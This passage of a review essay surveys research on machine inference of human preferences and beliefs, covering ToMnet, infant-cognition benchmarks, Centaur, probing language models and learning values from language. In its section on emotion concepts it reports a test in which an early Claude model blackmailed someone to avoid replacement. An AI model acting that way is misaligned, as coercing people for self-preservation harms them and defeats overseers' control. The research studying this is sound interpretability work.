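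In one experiment, each grid held four coloured objects, and each agent got nearly all its reward from one colour. The researchers limited ToMnet's summary of each agent to two numbers and plotted these for 100 agents. Agents with the same favourite colour were close together on the plot, even when ToMnet had learned only to predict the next step. Unlike inverse reinforcement learning, which must produce a reward function, ToMnet did not have to represent rewards.

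The summary was harder to interpret when the agents varied more. The researchers next used blind agents, agents with sight but no memory, and agents with both. A summary of two numbers was too small for good predictions, and the researchers could find little structure in a summary of eight. When they added a penalty for the amount of information in the summary, two of the numbers tracked the kind of agent and two others tracked its favourite object. For blind agents, which couldn't act on a favourite, the second pair stayed at its default.

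The summary also divided the agents without memory into two groups that the researchers hadn't known about. To find the difference, they gave the prediction net the average summary of each group and compared its predictions. One group explored the grid clockwise and the other anticlockwise, like people who find their way through a maze by keeping one hand on the wall.

ToMnet therefore formed a variable that worked as a preference, although it had no word or labelled slot for preference. It also used the variable, since an agent's past episodes can affect the predictions only through the summary. But the conditions were favourable, because agents in the first experiment differed mainly in which of four objects they wanted, and a good summary could hardly omit that.

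If every agent had liked the blue object best, ToMnet could have stored that preference in its weights, and no number in the summary would have tracked it. Something similar might happen with people. A network trained on thousands of households would need a number for how much Maria likes pasta, because tastes in food vary. Almost everyone wants to avoid freezing, so the network could build that into its general expectations about people. The most widely shared values might therefore be the hardest to find as separate variables.

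### A test of false belief in a grid world

Rabinowitz and colleagues also tested whether ToMnet could predict the behaviour of mistaken agents. These agents had to reach a star before going to their favourite object. When an agent reached the star, the objects had a one in ten chance of changing places. ToMnet could see the whole grid, but the agent could see only the 5-by-5 area around it. If the change happened outside that area, the agent would head for where it had last seen its favourite.

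The researchers then set up a version of the story about Maxi and his chocolate. An agent saw the blue object it liked and walked away to the star, and then the object moved. ToMnet predicted that the agent would be much less likely to turn back if it could see the change, but would go back as before if it couldn't. ToMnet didn't separate the two cases sharply, because it somewhat overestimated how much distant changes would affect the agents. A ToMnet trained only on examples where objects stayed in place showed much the same pattern.

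*Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) describes a later replication that also predicted agents' paths accurately. It attributes this success mainly to patterns in the training data, about a tenth of which were false-belief scenarios. That can't fully explain the original result, because ToMnet did as well without such scenarios. But ToMnet might have learned a simpler rule from ordinary episodes, that agents react to nearby objects and otherwise carry on as they were. It would then make the right predictions without representing where an agent thinks anything is. Povinelli made the same objection to experiments on animals.

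Rabinowitz and colleagues also trained a ToMnet to predict what agents believed. They gave the simulated agents an extra output that reported where each object was likely to be, and ToMnet learned to predict these reports from the agents' behaviour. The reports came from the same internal activity as the agents' actions but had no effect on those actions. The researchers doubted that this method would scale, partly because people rarely supply a full record of their beliefs for a network to learn from.

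Other researchers extended the design. *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (2023) describes ToMnet+, which infers social relationships between agents, and Trait-ToM, which stores an agent's character in rapidly changing connection weights instead of a list of numbers. *ToMCAT* (2025) uses a ToMnet to help simulated agents cooperate in teams.

### What built-in preferences add

ToMnet's training and test episodes were mostly of the same kind. *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) tests whether such networks can combine what they have learned in a new situation, as infants seem to. Each test shows a network eight short animations in which, for example, a shape repeatedly goes to one of two objects. A ninth animation then ends either as expected or unexpectedly. The network passes if its prediction error is larger for the unexpected ending, so guessing would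 score 50 per cent.

Some of the 28,000 training episodes showed a shape travelling to a single object, and others showed a shape choosing consistently between two objects right beside it. None combined these by showing a shape travelling across the grid to its favourite of two objects.

Gandhi and colleagues trained three networks with designs inspired by ToMnet. In the Preference task, based on Woodward's experiment with the two toys, the objects changed places before the ninth animation. The networks scored 26.3, 48.3 and 47.6 per cent, where a network that favoured neither outcome would score about 50. The first network scored well below that because it tended to predict that the shape would return to the same place rather than the same object. The predictions of the other two mostly didn't depend on what the shape had chosen before, and in about 70 per cent of trials they predicted that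 it would go to the closer object.

A model with built-in concepts did far better. In *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind*, Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues (2022) gave their model two variables for each agent. One holds the agent's preferences, as a probability of choosing each object. The other, β, measures how efficiently the agent moves, much as it measured how reliably Maria chose her lunch. The model assumes that an agent picks a goal from the objects it can reach, according to its preferences, and then plans a route.

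A small example shows how much the result depends on these assumptions. Suppose the model starts as if the agent had already chosen each of two objects, one red and one blue, once. After the agent has gone to the blue object eight times, the model gives blue a probability of 9/10 and red 1/10. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues measure surprise partly by how far these probabilities change once the agent's goal becomes clear.

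| What happens in the ninth animation | Probability of red beforehand | Surprise when the agent goes to red |
|---|---|---|
| Same agent, both objects within reach | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| New agent, both objects within reach | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Same agent, blue object blocked | 1 | 0 |

The model doesn't need training on any of these cases to rank them correctly. A preference, by its nature, belongs to a particular agent, stays with the object when the object moves, and can't be satisfied by something out of reach. Across the benchmark's tasks, the full model scored between 94.9 and 99.7 per cent.

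This is good evidence that a slot for preferences helps a system generalise from a few observations, though the comparison isn't equal. The networks had to work from pixels or learned features of the video, while Zhi-Xuan and colleagues gave their model the positions of the agents and objects, along with rules for how barriers and keys work. They also adjusted the last stage of the model, which turns surprise into a judgement, using artificial episodes similar to the tests. For this reason, *Neural Reasoning about Agents' Goals, Preferences, and Actions* (Bortoletto, Shi and Bulling, 2024) does not compare its own network with Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' model.

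It also isn't clear that infants would pass. Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues (2023), in *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines*, showed the animations to 11-month-olds over video calls. The 58 infants in the main experiment looked longer when a shape switched to a new object and when a shape that had always taken efficient routes took a detour. They showed no clear expectations on the other four tasks. For instance, they didn't distinguish between a shape that abandoned its favourite object and one whose favourite was blocked.

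Stojnić and colleagues suggest several reasons. The infants may have taken a new arrangement of barriers for a different place, and they had no experience with the key that removed a barrier. But on these results, the Bayesian model's near-perfect scores are closer to what the benchmark's designers expected infants to know than to what the infants did.

The networks resembled the infants even less. The researchers put infants' looking times and the networks' prediction errors on the same scale and measured the average distance between them over the six tasks. The distance was between 0.297 and 0.492 for the three networks, but only 0.143 for an imaginary observer with no expectations.

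### Have newer networks caught up?

Two later networks did better on parts of the benchmark. *Comparing Intuitions about Agents' Goals, Preferences and Actions* (Hein and Diepold, 2023) used a video transformer, which can relate any part of one frame to parts of others. Bortoletto and colleagues built IRENE, which represents each frame as a graph of the shapes and their relative positions. The table gives each system's accuracy in per cent.

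| Task | Three original networks | Video transformer | IRENE | Bayesian model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite object changes place | 26.3–48.3 | 80.8 | 48.5 | 99.7 |
| New agent with unknown tastes | 48.2–50.3 | 49.2 | 74.9 | 99.2 |
| Favourite object is blocked | 74.0–81.6 | 85.5 | 85.8 | 99.7 |
| Agent has always taken detours | 50.1–73.8 | 34.1 | 85.7 | 96.6 |
| Agent uses a key to remove a barrier | 67.0–79.9 | 84.7 | 71.5 | 98.5 |

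The video transformer usually predicted that the shape would go to its preferred object when the object was in a new place, but it predicted the same for new shapes. It may have learned that shapes in general go to that object, rather than that one particular shape prefers it. Hein and Diepold found that in 27.9 per cent of cases the predicted frames showed the familiar shape in place of the new one. The model also often predicted that a key would vanish at the shape's first step, even when the key was far away, because in training the key was always next to the shape.

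Conversely, IRENE was fairly good at connecting a preference with a particular agent, but no better than chance when the objects changed places. This is possibly because the favourite object stays in roughly the same place throughout the eight introductory animations of the Preference task, so it's unclear whether the agent prefers the object or the place. In the task with a new agent, the objects move around from the start, so IRENE may have learned preferences for objects when the data ruled out preferences for places. IRENE also had more help than the video transformer, because its graphs identified which shape was the agent.

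Neither network learned everything the concept of preference involves, but each learned some of it without a built-in slot for preferences. Both networks are tiny by present standards. The video transformer has about 770,000 parameters, while large language models have many billions, so its failures are poor evidence about what larger networks can learn.

Larger and more recent systems have had mixed results. Li, Yasuda and colleagues (2024), in *An Infant-Cognition Inspired Machine Benchmark for Identifying Agency, Affiliation, Belief, and Intention*, trained another transformer that beat earlier networks on the original benchmark but did poorly on eight new tasks, which included false beliefs and helping. But *BabyReasoningBench* (2026) reports that most simple tasks from developmental psychology are trivial for today's best language models when put into words. Two small models trained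 on amounts of text closer to what a child hears had trouble with them. Training on more text improved these models' reasoning about causes and physical events, but their success on questions about beliefs depended heavily on the wording.

Real scenes were still harder in 2025. *Embodied AI Agents* (2025) describes a test in which a system has to infer the goal of someone wearing a recording device, using video, sound and digital records such as past activity. People chose the right goal from a list 93 per cent of the time, and the best model that combined vision and language did so 84 per cent of the time. Without a list, the models suggested relevant goals only 55 per cent of the time. Maria's assistant would usually have to work out what she wants without a list.

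### Centaur

A language model can also predict people's behavior well without any obvious variable for what they want. In *Centaur* (2024, published in *Nature* in 2025), Binz, Akata and colleagues further trained Llama 3.1, an open language model with 70 billion parameters, on written transcripts of 160 psychology experiments. More than 60,000 people made over ten million choices in these experiments, which covered tasks such as gambling, memory and learning which of several slot machines pays best.

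The researchers tested Centaur on people whose transcripts it hadn't seen. They measured its average negative log-likelihood, which is lower when a model gives higher probabilities to the choices people made. Centaur scored 0.44, and the specialised models that psychologists had built for these tasks scored 0.56. This means Centaur typically gave a probability of about 0.64 (*e*⁻⁰·⁴⁴) to the choice a person made, compared with 0.57 for the specialised models. Centaur also did well when the researchers changed the story around a task, for example by replacing spaceships with magic carpets.

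Critics accept most of these figures but dispute that Centaur is a model of the mind. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls Centaur a model of behaviour without cognition because it proposes no mechanism for how people decide. The paper adds that Centaur would probably fit any data with enough regularity, including data that didn't come from people. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that comparing outputs can't distinguish a system that thinks from one that doesn't, and that a loose resemblance between neural networks and brains can't either.

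These arguments show that good predictions aren't enough to establish how Centaur works internally, but not that it lacks a variable for what people want. Experiments on the model itself are more useful here. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues found that Centaur could recall 256 digits in a memory test in which people usually manage about seven. So it doesn't have a human limit on memory, even if it predicts the results of ordinary experiments well.

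Wei Liu and Nai Ding came closer to testing for goals by changing the instructions in several tasks, in one case telling the participant to give the same response every time. A person given these instructions would have behaved completely differently, but Centaur often still predicted the original participants' choices. In this respect it behaved more like the bare mapping *g* than like *f*.

An internal number in Centaur might still function as a small part of a person's values. Centaur takes in the choices the person has already made in an experiment before predicting the next one. If they have turned down several risky gambles, a number that records this caution would improve Centaur's later predictions.

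The training data limit what Centaur could learn about people's values. Each transcript covers one participant's session in one experiment, so training never required Centaur to connect a person's attitude to gambling with the same person's patience or generosity. In most of the experiments, the researchers also told people what to aim for, usually points or money. A model trained on transcripts of Maria looking for the best slot machine could learn how she explores, but learning that she cares about her father would do little to improve its predictions.

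### Reading beliefs inside a language model

Researchers often test whether a network has a variable like this by training a probe, a simple classifier, on the network's internal activity. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) applies this method to short stories in which a character either notices or misses a change. Probes trained on the activity of individual components of a language model could predict whether a statement was true according to the character and whether it was true according to someone who knew the whole story. The model's activity therefore contained information that distinguished the two points of view.

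But a probe can succeed without finding anything the network uses. Suppose a network that predicts Maria's thermostat setting has two internal numbers, *x* and *y*. Both are 1 on evenings when she wants warmth and 0 on other evenings, and the network's prediction is 18 + 10*x*. A probe trained on *y* will identify her wish perfectly, even though the prediction doesn't depend on *y*. Similarly, the reported beliefs of ToMnet's simulated agents were readable but didn't guide their actions.

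Another problem is that flexible probes can learn the answer themselves. John Hewitt and Percy Liang showed in 2019 that some probes could learn to match words with randomly assigned labels. Yanai Elazar and colleagues later removed information about grammar from a language model's activity and measured how much worse it became at predicting words. The drop in accuracy didn't correspond to how easily a probe could read the information before it was removed.

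Elazar's experiment is an intervention, which means changing a network's internal activity to see how the output changes. In the example, setting *y* to 0 leaves the prediction at 28 degrees, while setting *x* to 0 lowers it to 18, so the network uses *x* and not *y*. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* also reports interventions. Pushing the activity along the directions found with the probes greatly changed how well the models answered questions about characters' beliefs.

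Even after an intervention, it may be unclear what a variable represents. In the thermostat network, *x* might represent Maria's wish to be warm or a cold evening. If it represents her wish, lowering it should also make the network predict that she leaves her blanket in the cupboard, without changing its forecast of the outdoor temperature. And if the input indicates that the boiler is broken, a high *x* should make the network predict that she looks for a heater instead of turning the dial. Researchers also have to avoid setting activity to levels that never occur naturally, because the network may then give odd answers for unrelated reasons.

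In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025), Nikhil Prakash and colleagues made much more precise interventions on the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, using stories such as one in which Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model marks the characters, containers and drinks by the order in which they appear, and stores these marks together. When someone asks what Bob thinks is in the bottle, the model uses the marks for Bob and the bottle to find the mark for the drink, and uses that to retrieve the word "beer".

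If a story states that Bob can see Carla, the model creates another mark to record this and uses it to add her actions to what he knows. To test each step, the researchers copied the relevant activity from one story into another and checked whether the answer changed as their account predicted. It did, so the model uses these marks to answer.

This resembles registration in Butterfill and Apperly's minimal theory of mind. It works well for missed events, but the experiment doesn't show how a model would represent a mistaken theory, such as Maria's about her boiler. Current language models can explain that mistake in words, but finding the variable they use for it would take a separate experiment.

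### Whose preferences are they?

The belief experiments examine how a model represents other people, whereas research on values in language models often measures which outcomes the model itself tends to favour. These can easily differ. A model could predict that Maria's father would gladly pay for heating at 16 degrees and still recommend saving the money, if the model itself tends to favour low bills.

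Mantas Mazeika and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety studied these tendencies in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They gave language models pairs of outcomes, drawn from a list of 500, and asked which one the model would prefer. They put each pair in both orders so that a habit of picking the first answer would cancel out. Then they fitted a utility to each outcome, with an average μ and a variance σ², so that the probability of choosing *x* over *y* was

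P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ converts the scaled difference into a probability, equal to one half when the two averages are the same.

Such a fit can fail. A model might prefer apples to cake, cake to pasta and pasta to apples, and no set of numbers can represent that. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models had fewer of these cycles and that utilities described their choices better. In larger models, the utility of an uncertain outcome was also closer to the average utility of its possible results. The researchers could use probes to read the utilities from the models' internal activity, again more accurately in larger models, and they concluded that value systems emerge as models grow.

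Some of the values were disturbing. By the researchers' calculation, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. This figure depends on a further step, which can turn a moderate preference in a forced choice into a shocking exchange rate. The researchers assumed that the utility of saving *N* lives in a country is *a* ln *N* + *b* and fitted *a* and *b* for each country. Suppose *a* is 0.5 for two countries, *b* is higher by 1 for the first, and every σ is 1. A model would then choose one life in the first country over one in the second about 76 per cent of the time, but saving one life in the first would have the same utility as saving about 7.4 (*e*²) in the second.

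The model also had to pick one of the two outcomes. Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell questioned this kind of measurement in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), a study of how researchers measure the cultural values of language models. They found that small changes in a question's format could greatly change the values a model appeared to have. They also repeated the comparison of lives with an option to value both sides equally, and GPT-4o mostly chose that option.

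This makes it doubtful that GPT-4o had a settled view about the worth of different nationalities. It is weaker evidence against the broader finding, since random answers would have produced many more cycles, and it isn't obvious why larger models would answer more consistently if nothing stable produced their answers. A reasonable reading is that larger models give more consistent answers to a particular kind of question. Without an intervention, a probe that reads the utilities can't show whether they also guide what the models do when they book a flight or advise Maria's father.

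Even a perfectly stable utility of this kind wouldn't be a model of what people value. To look for one, researchers could ask the network which outcome Maria would choose, look for internal activity that predicts the answer, and check whether that activity changes when the question is about her father. They could then compare it with the activity behind the network's own choice. If the two were the same, the network might be using its own tendencies to predict Maria's choice, or it might have learned those tendencies by imitating people like her.

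### Emotion concepts in Claude

Anthropic's researchers intervened on a related kind of variable in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026). They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters who felt each of 171 emotions, such as happy, afraid and brooding. They then averaged the model's activity on the stories for each emotion to get a pattern, or vector, that they could look for elsewhere.

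The vectors responded to more than emotional words. In one test, a user mentioned taking a dose of a painkiller, and the researchers varied only the amount. As the dose rose to dangerous levels, the "afraid" vector became more active just before Claude's reply and the "calm" vector became less active. The user had given no sign of fear, so the activity reflected more than the user's feelings. It followed how bad the situation was for the user, which is closer to welfare than to preference.

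The vectors also affected Claude's own behaviour. In a test scenario where an early version of the model could blackmail someone to avoid being replaced, it did so 22 per cent of the time. Strengthening the vector for "desperate" raised the rate to 72 per cent, and strengthening the one for "calm" lowered it to zero. Other experiments changed which activities the model said it would prefer. Anthropic doesn't take these effects as evidence that the model feels anything.

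The same research hints at how a model could keep its own side of a conversation separate from the user's. It found different patterns for the current speaker's emotion and the other party's, and the model used both patterns whether the user was the speaker or the other party. This resembles the single bit in a chess program that records whose turn it is.

No one built a variable for fear into Claude, so these variables are learned, and the interventions show that they have some effect on its behavior. But Claude learned from an enormous amount of human writing about emotions, and the researchers started their search from a list of English words. Their results therefore can't show whether a network would form the same concepts without language, and their method could miss a variable that no word on the list describes.

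The vectors also mostly tracked the emotion relevant to the current passage, not a lasting state of one person. If Maria's father mentions that he is cold and then asks about a train, the activity connected with his discomfort may fade while the model looks up the timetable. To help him properly, an assistant would also need to keep track of how much he minds the cold, so that it can take this into account when he asks which platform to wait on.

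## Does language help a system learn what people value?

Maria's father could save the assistant a lot of guesswork by telling it that he can't stand the cold. The assistant would still have to interpret his words, as it does his other behaviour, but one sentence might replace many evenings of watching him adjust the thermostat. Researchers have measured this advantage in several ways, and some of their experiments help show whether it comes from the words themselves or from the distinctions they express.

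### One cup and one sentence

Suppose Maria teaches a robot arm to carry her coffee across the desk by guiding it along a route 20 cm lower than the direct one and 20 cm further from her laptop. She may want the cup low so that it spills less, or she may want it away from the laptop. The system starts by giving each explanation a probability of one half. It uses the noisy-choice formula with β = 1 and counts every 10 cm in the right direction as one unit of reward. Under either explanation, she would choose her route over the direct one with probability 1/(1 + *e*⁻²), or about 0.88. The two explanations therefore remain equally probable, however often she repeats the demonstration.

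She could separate the two possibilities by choosing between a low route near the laptop and a higher one further away. She would choose the higher route with probability 0.88 if she cares about the laptop and 0.12 if she cares about height. Or she could say, "Keep it away from my laptop." Suppose people who care about the laptop would say this 90 per cent of the time, and people who care about height 1 per cent of the time.

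| What Maria does | Probability that the laptop is what matters |
|---|---|
| Demonstrates the low, distant route any number of times | 50% |
| Then demonstrates a high, distant route once | 88% |
| Demonstrates the high, distant route twice | 98% |
| Says the sentence instead | 99% |

In this example, the sentence gives slightly more information about what she values than two well-chosen demonstrations, and it would give more if there were more things she might care about. It doesn't specify how far away is far enough, but her route helps to show this. The result also depends on the figures of 90 and 1 per cent, which set how closely her speech reflects her values, as β does for her movement.

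*Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for this kind of problem. A robot arm hands over a coffee mug near a table, a laptop and a person. A simulated user can like, dislike or ignore each of five features, such as the mug's distance from the laptop, which makes 242 possible preferences. A language model reads the user's instruction and marks which of the 19 numbers describing the scene are relevant to it. During training, the system randomly changes the irrelevant numbers and penalises the reward model whenever its output changes as a result.

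An earlier method, which gave the reward model the same sentences but didn't mark anything as irrelevant, needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations to do as well. Because both methods used language, this result shows only the benefit of using a sentence to rule things out. Deleting the numbers that the language model marked as irrelevant worked poorly, because some of them mattered. Such mistakes did less harm when the method used the penalty instead.

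Real instructions are often vaguer than Maria's. When a user said only "Stay away", the system gave a language model the demonstration and the shortest possible route, and asked it to explain the difference. Neither the words nor the demonstration would have been enough alone in these cases, but with both, the model's suggestions included the right meaning 76 per cent of the time.

Yang, Jun and colleagues (2024) compared language with wordless feedback in *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback*. In the wordless version, people watched a robot make two movements and chose the better one. Each choice can at most halve the number of possible preferences, so identifying one of 242 would take at least eight choices. In the language version, people watched one movement and said how to improve it, for example by moving farther from the stove. The system had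 learned to represent movements and sentences as lists of numbers in the same space, so it could add a sentence's list to a movement's list to represent an imaginary, better movement. The system was also built on the assumption that people mention the improvement they want most.

In the study with real users, learning from language was 11.3 per cent more time-efficient and received 23.9 per cent higher ratings. This is a clear advantage, but smaller than one might expect from the argument about halving possibilities. People take time to think of something to say, and the system can misunderstand them.

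### Learning from ordinary remarks

People don't always give instructions when they teach. In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2020), pairs of people played a game in which a learner had eight seconds to collect coloured shapes worth between −10 and 10 points. Only the teacher could see what each shape was worth, and after each round the teacher could send the learner any message. Of the 1,040 messages, 63 per cent contained praise or criticism, such as "Good job", 34 per cent described the shapes, and only 6 per cent told the learner what they should have done.

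To learn from such messages, the researchers' program first estimates how positive a message is, then works out what it refers to. "Good job" refers to whatever the learner has just collected, while "Yellow is bad" refers to every yellow shape. The program then looks for weights that explain the teacher's reactions:

sentiment ≈ *f* · *w*,

where *f* lists the features the message refers to and *w* the value of each feature to the teacher. This is very close to inverse reinforcement learning, with remarks in place of actions.

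The researchers paired 148 new teachers with three versions of the artificial learner. The literal version got 34.7 per cent of the maximum score on average, and a neural network trained on the earlier conversations got 35.0. The third version made two more assumptions about how people talk. It treated a neutral mention, such as "pink circles", as a recommendation, and it lowered the value of anything the teacher didn't mention. This version got 42.8 per cent. Human learners, who had the advantage of seeing their scores, did slightly better, at 44.3 per cent.

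Much of what the learner gained from language therefore depended on its model of the speaker. The second assumption suits a game in which few things matter and teachers mention the most valuable ones, but it would be dangerous in a home. If Maria's father complained about draughts every evening and never mentioned carbon monoxide, the assistant would gradually conclude that he didn't mind carbon monoxide. People don't mention many of their most important values because they expect everyone to share them.

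In *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction*, Peng, Bobu and colleagues (2024) tried to infer preferences that people leave out of their instructions. In one demonstration, a person steered a walking robot straight across a shirt on the floor but around a drill, although the instruction mentioned neither. The system prompted GPT-4 with the contents of the two scenes and the fact that the person had behaved differently, to get a preference that would explain the difference. With an answer such as "avoid electronics", the robot could deal with objects it hadn't met in training, and it learned to walk around a laptop after seeing someone avoid only a drill.

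A drill and a laptop look quite different, so a system that compared only their shapes would probably not have treated them alike. The robot used a category that people have a word for to extend a value to a new case. But the person might have avoided the drill because it was sharp, in which case the robot would have learned the wrong lesson. GPT-4 chose the reason that seemed most likely for people in general. Another version of the system asked the user when it was uncertain, which helped with personal preferences such as a favourite food.

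Peng and colleagues also tested the method in nine simulated scenarios against two baselines. One learned from images and the instruction, and the other used a language model to pick out relevant objects from the instruction alone. The method tended to do better, but the difference was statistically significant in only four scenarios. Both baselines also used language, as did those in *Masked IRL*.

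### When words stop working

*Show or Tell?* (Sumers, Ho and Griffiths, 2020) used a similar game to separate the effect of words from the effect of shared distinctions. Some teachers sent messages, while others replayed the round as the learner watched. The learner always saw each object's colour and shape, which determined how many points it was worth. Half the teachers also saw the colours and shapes, while the other half saw only the points.

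| How the teacher taught | Teacher saw colours and shapes | Teacher saw only points |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | 100 | 59 |
| Demonstrations | 98 | 105 |

The table gives the learners' average final scores. Players with no teacher also averaged 59, so messages from teachers who couldn't see the colours and shapes didn't improve scores. These teachers could use any English word, including "pink" and "circle", but they didn't know which objects the words applied to. They commented instead on particular objects, such as the one in the top left corner, and these comments were of little use in the next round.

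Demonstrations worked equally well whether or not teachers could see the colours, because a teacher could collect the valuable objects and leave the learner to work out what they had in common. But the learners' later choices suggest that demonstrations gave them a rougher idea of the rule. They learned that circles were good, but only learners who got messages from teachers who could see the colours gave enough extra weight to pink circles, which were worth the most.

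Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023), in a follow-up also called *Show or tell?*, varied the complexity of the rule. With 208 pairs of players, messages and demonstrations both worked for simple rules, such as one that made all blue objects valuable. Messages worked better for more complex rules, such as one that made filled pink shapes and hollow blue shapes valuable. Learners who saw only demonstrations tended to infer a simpler rule. A second experiment, with 284 pairs, hid the features from some teachers, which again badly impaired the messages but not the demonstrations.

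Language therefore has an advantage for complex rules, but only if the speaker and listener can already pick out the same features. If Maria's assistant measures only temperature, her father's remark that the flat is draughty won't help it identify which evenings are draughty. But if he complains on only some of the evenings when the thermometer reads 20 degrees, the assistant has evidence that something it doesn't measure matters to him. It could use this evidence to discover the missing dimensions that worried Steiner, if its designers let it add new variables.

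The advantage doesn't depend on an existing human language either. In *Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems* (2023), neural networks that started with no conventions learned to teach one another by sending messages and by demonstrating, with clear trade-offs between the two.

People can also make demonstrations more informative without saying anything. In *Showing versus Doing*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) compared people who were simply completing a task on a grid of tiles with people who were showing someone else how to do it. The demonstrators visited a greater variety of safe tiles and retraced their steps an average of 1.38 times, compared with 0.10 for the others. Retracing steps wastes effort if the only aim is to reach a goal, but it signals that the tiles are safe. An observer who assumed that the demonstrator was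 just being efficient could draw the wrong conclusion, perhaps that the person enjoyed going over the same tiles.

### Similarity without sentences

A learner could get some of these shared distinctions without exchanging words. *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2023) tested this with 50 short descriptions of actions. One group of people rated how moral each action was from 0 to 100, and another rated how similar the actions were. The researchers gave a simple learning agent a table of the similarities but not the moral ratings. At each step, the agent chose one of ten actions and received a reward based on that action's moral rating. Actions rated below 50 counted as bad.

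The agent assumes that similar actions have similar values, so the table determines what it learns from each mistake. Three of the actions were stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper, paying for a coffee and refusing to pay for a taxi ride. Suppose the agent has learned that the theft rates 10 and the coffee 80. If the taxi case is nine times as similar to the theft as to the coffee in the table, a weighted average gives the taxi case a value of 17.

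As a control, the researchers also made a table from the lengths of the descriptions. The sentence about the taxi is 8 characters longer than the one about coffee and 17 longer than the one about theft. If similarity is inversely proportional to these differences, the weighted average is about 58, and the agent will try cheating the driver.

Over 1,000 steps, the agent with people's similarity judgements took about 38 bad actions, compared with 594 for the agent with the table of lengths. On 25 actions that neither had tried before, the numbers were 18 and 438. When the researchers instead rewarded the agents for choosing longer descriptions, the agent with the table of lengths made fewer bad choices during learning, 31 compared with 72. Human-like similarities therefore help an agent learn human values in particular, rather than helping it learn in general.

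Description length is a very weak baseline, so comparing more sensible similarity tables gives better evidence. The researchers took a table of similarities from each of 20 language and text-embedding models. The more closely a model's table matched people's judgements, the better the agent did on new actions, with a correlation of 0.63 for morality. They found similar results for most of the ten values they tested, including fairness, honesty and loyalty. The exception was difficulty, where a closer match with people didn't help the agent with new actions. Wynn and colleagues suspect that this is because people differ so much on what counts as difficult.

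This is fairly good evidence that a learner can benefit from human distinctions without words for them, since the agent worked only with a table of numbers. But people produced the table by reading sentences. They may also have judged two actions to be similar because both seemed wrong, in which case the table already contained part of what the agent was supposed to learn.

Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, give a general definition of what it means for a robot to share a person's distinctions. If φ_H is the list of things the person pays attention to and φ_R is the robot's list, their measure of alignment is

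ψ = −min_F Σ ‖*F*ᵀφ_R − φ_H‖² − λ dim(φ_R).

The first part measures how accurately a simple conversion, *F*, can recover the person's list from the robot's across all situations. If Maria thinks of the cup's distance from her laptop in centimetres and the robot records it in inches, the error is zero. If the robot records only the cup's height, no conversion can recover the distance. The second part penalises long lists. Without it, a robot could do well by storing every pixel from its camera, and it might then learn that Maria's wishes depend on the cup's colour.

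The formula doesn't require names for the items on either list. But nobody can observe φ_H directly, so designers have to learn about it by asking people to label features, compare situations or demonstrate tasks. After reviewing more than 100 papers, Bobu and colleagues concluded that better-structured representations lead to better alignment but always demand more human effort. Language can reduce that effort. In Peng and colleagues' user study, the 12 participants found it much less tiring and frustrating to state a preference in a sentence than to pick the relevant features from a list.

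### Scores, named concepts and written principles

Developers of language models usually use comparisons to learn what people prefer. People choose the better of two answers, and a reward model learns to give each answer a score that predicts these choices through the noisy-choice formula with β = 1. Suppose Maria's father asks why his radiator is cold, and two answers score 2.3 and 1.1. The model then predicts that people will choose the first 77 per cent of the time. We can't tell from the scores whether the first answer is more accurate, more polite or merely longer.

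A reward model can instead rate each answer on named concepts and then combine the ratings. Haoxiang Wang and colleagues built such a model in 2024, with 19 ratings for qualities such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. A second network sets the weight of each rating for a given question. On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model picks the better of two answers, the full model scored 89.0, compared with 83.6 for a conventional reward model based on the same language model. The names alone probably don't explain this gain, because the new model also learned from detailed ratings that the conventional one didn't have. But the result shows that named concepts needn't make a reward model less accurate.

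But detailed ratings are expensive. In 2025, Sonia Laguna and colleagues introduced a method that asks people only for the concept ratings likely to be most informative. The model learned the concepts from fewer ratings and predicted preferences no less accurately.

The main risk with such a model is that it misses whatever its designers left off the list. If no concept covers condescension, the model must either ignore it or let it affect a rating with another name, such as helpfulness. Letting it affect another rating may keep the model accurate but make that rating's name misleading. Wang and colleagues found a similar problem with length. Most of their ratings tended to rise with verbosity, so they subtracted part of the verbosity rating from the others.

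Inverse constitutional AI, which Arduin Findeis and colleagues proposed in 2024, extracts principles from people's comparisons without needing a list of concepts in advance. A language model suggests principles, such as "prefer the shorter answer", that might explain each choice. The method then groups similar suggestions, tests how many choices each principle predicts correctly, and keeps the best few. To check the result, another language model uses only these principles to predict the original choices. In one test, the researchers reversed a set of human choices. A language model with no principles to follow predicted the reversed choices worse than chance, but a capable model did much better when given principles extracted from them.

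A short list of principles is much easier to read than thousands of comparisons, but it loses information about how much each principle matters. Suppose the list for Maria's father includes "be brief" and "explain the cause of the problem". The list doesn't show whether he would prefer a reply that explains the radiator problem in three more sentences or a shorter one that leaves out the explanation, whereas numerical scores for the two replies have to imply some answer. Findeis and colleagues also warn that different lists can explain the same choices equally well. The principles may therefore predict people's choices without being their reasons for making them, much as several reward functions can fit the same behaviour.

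### Giving a model reasons

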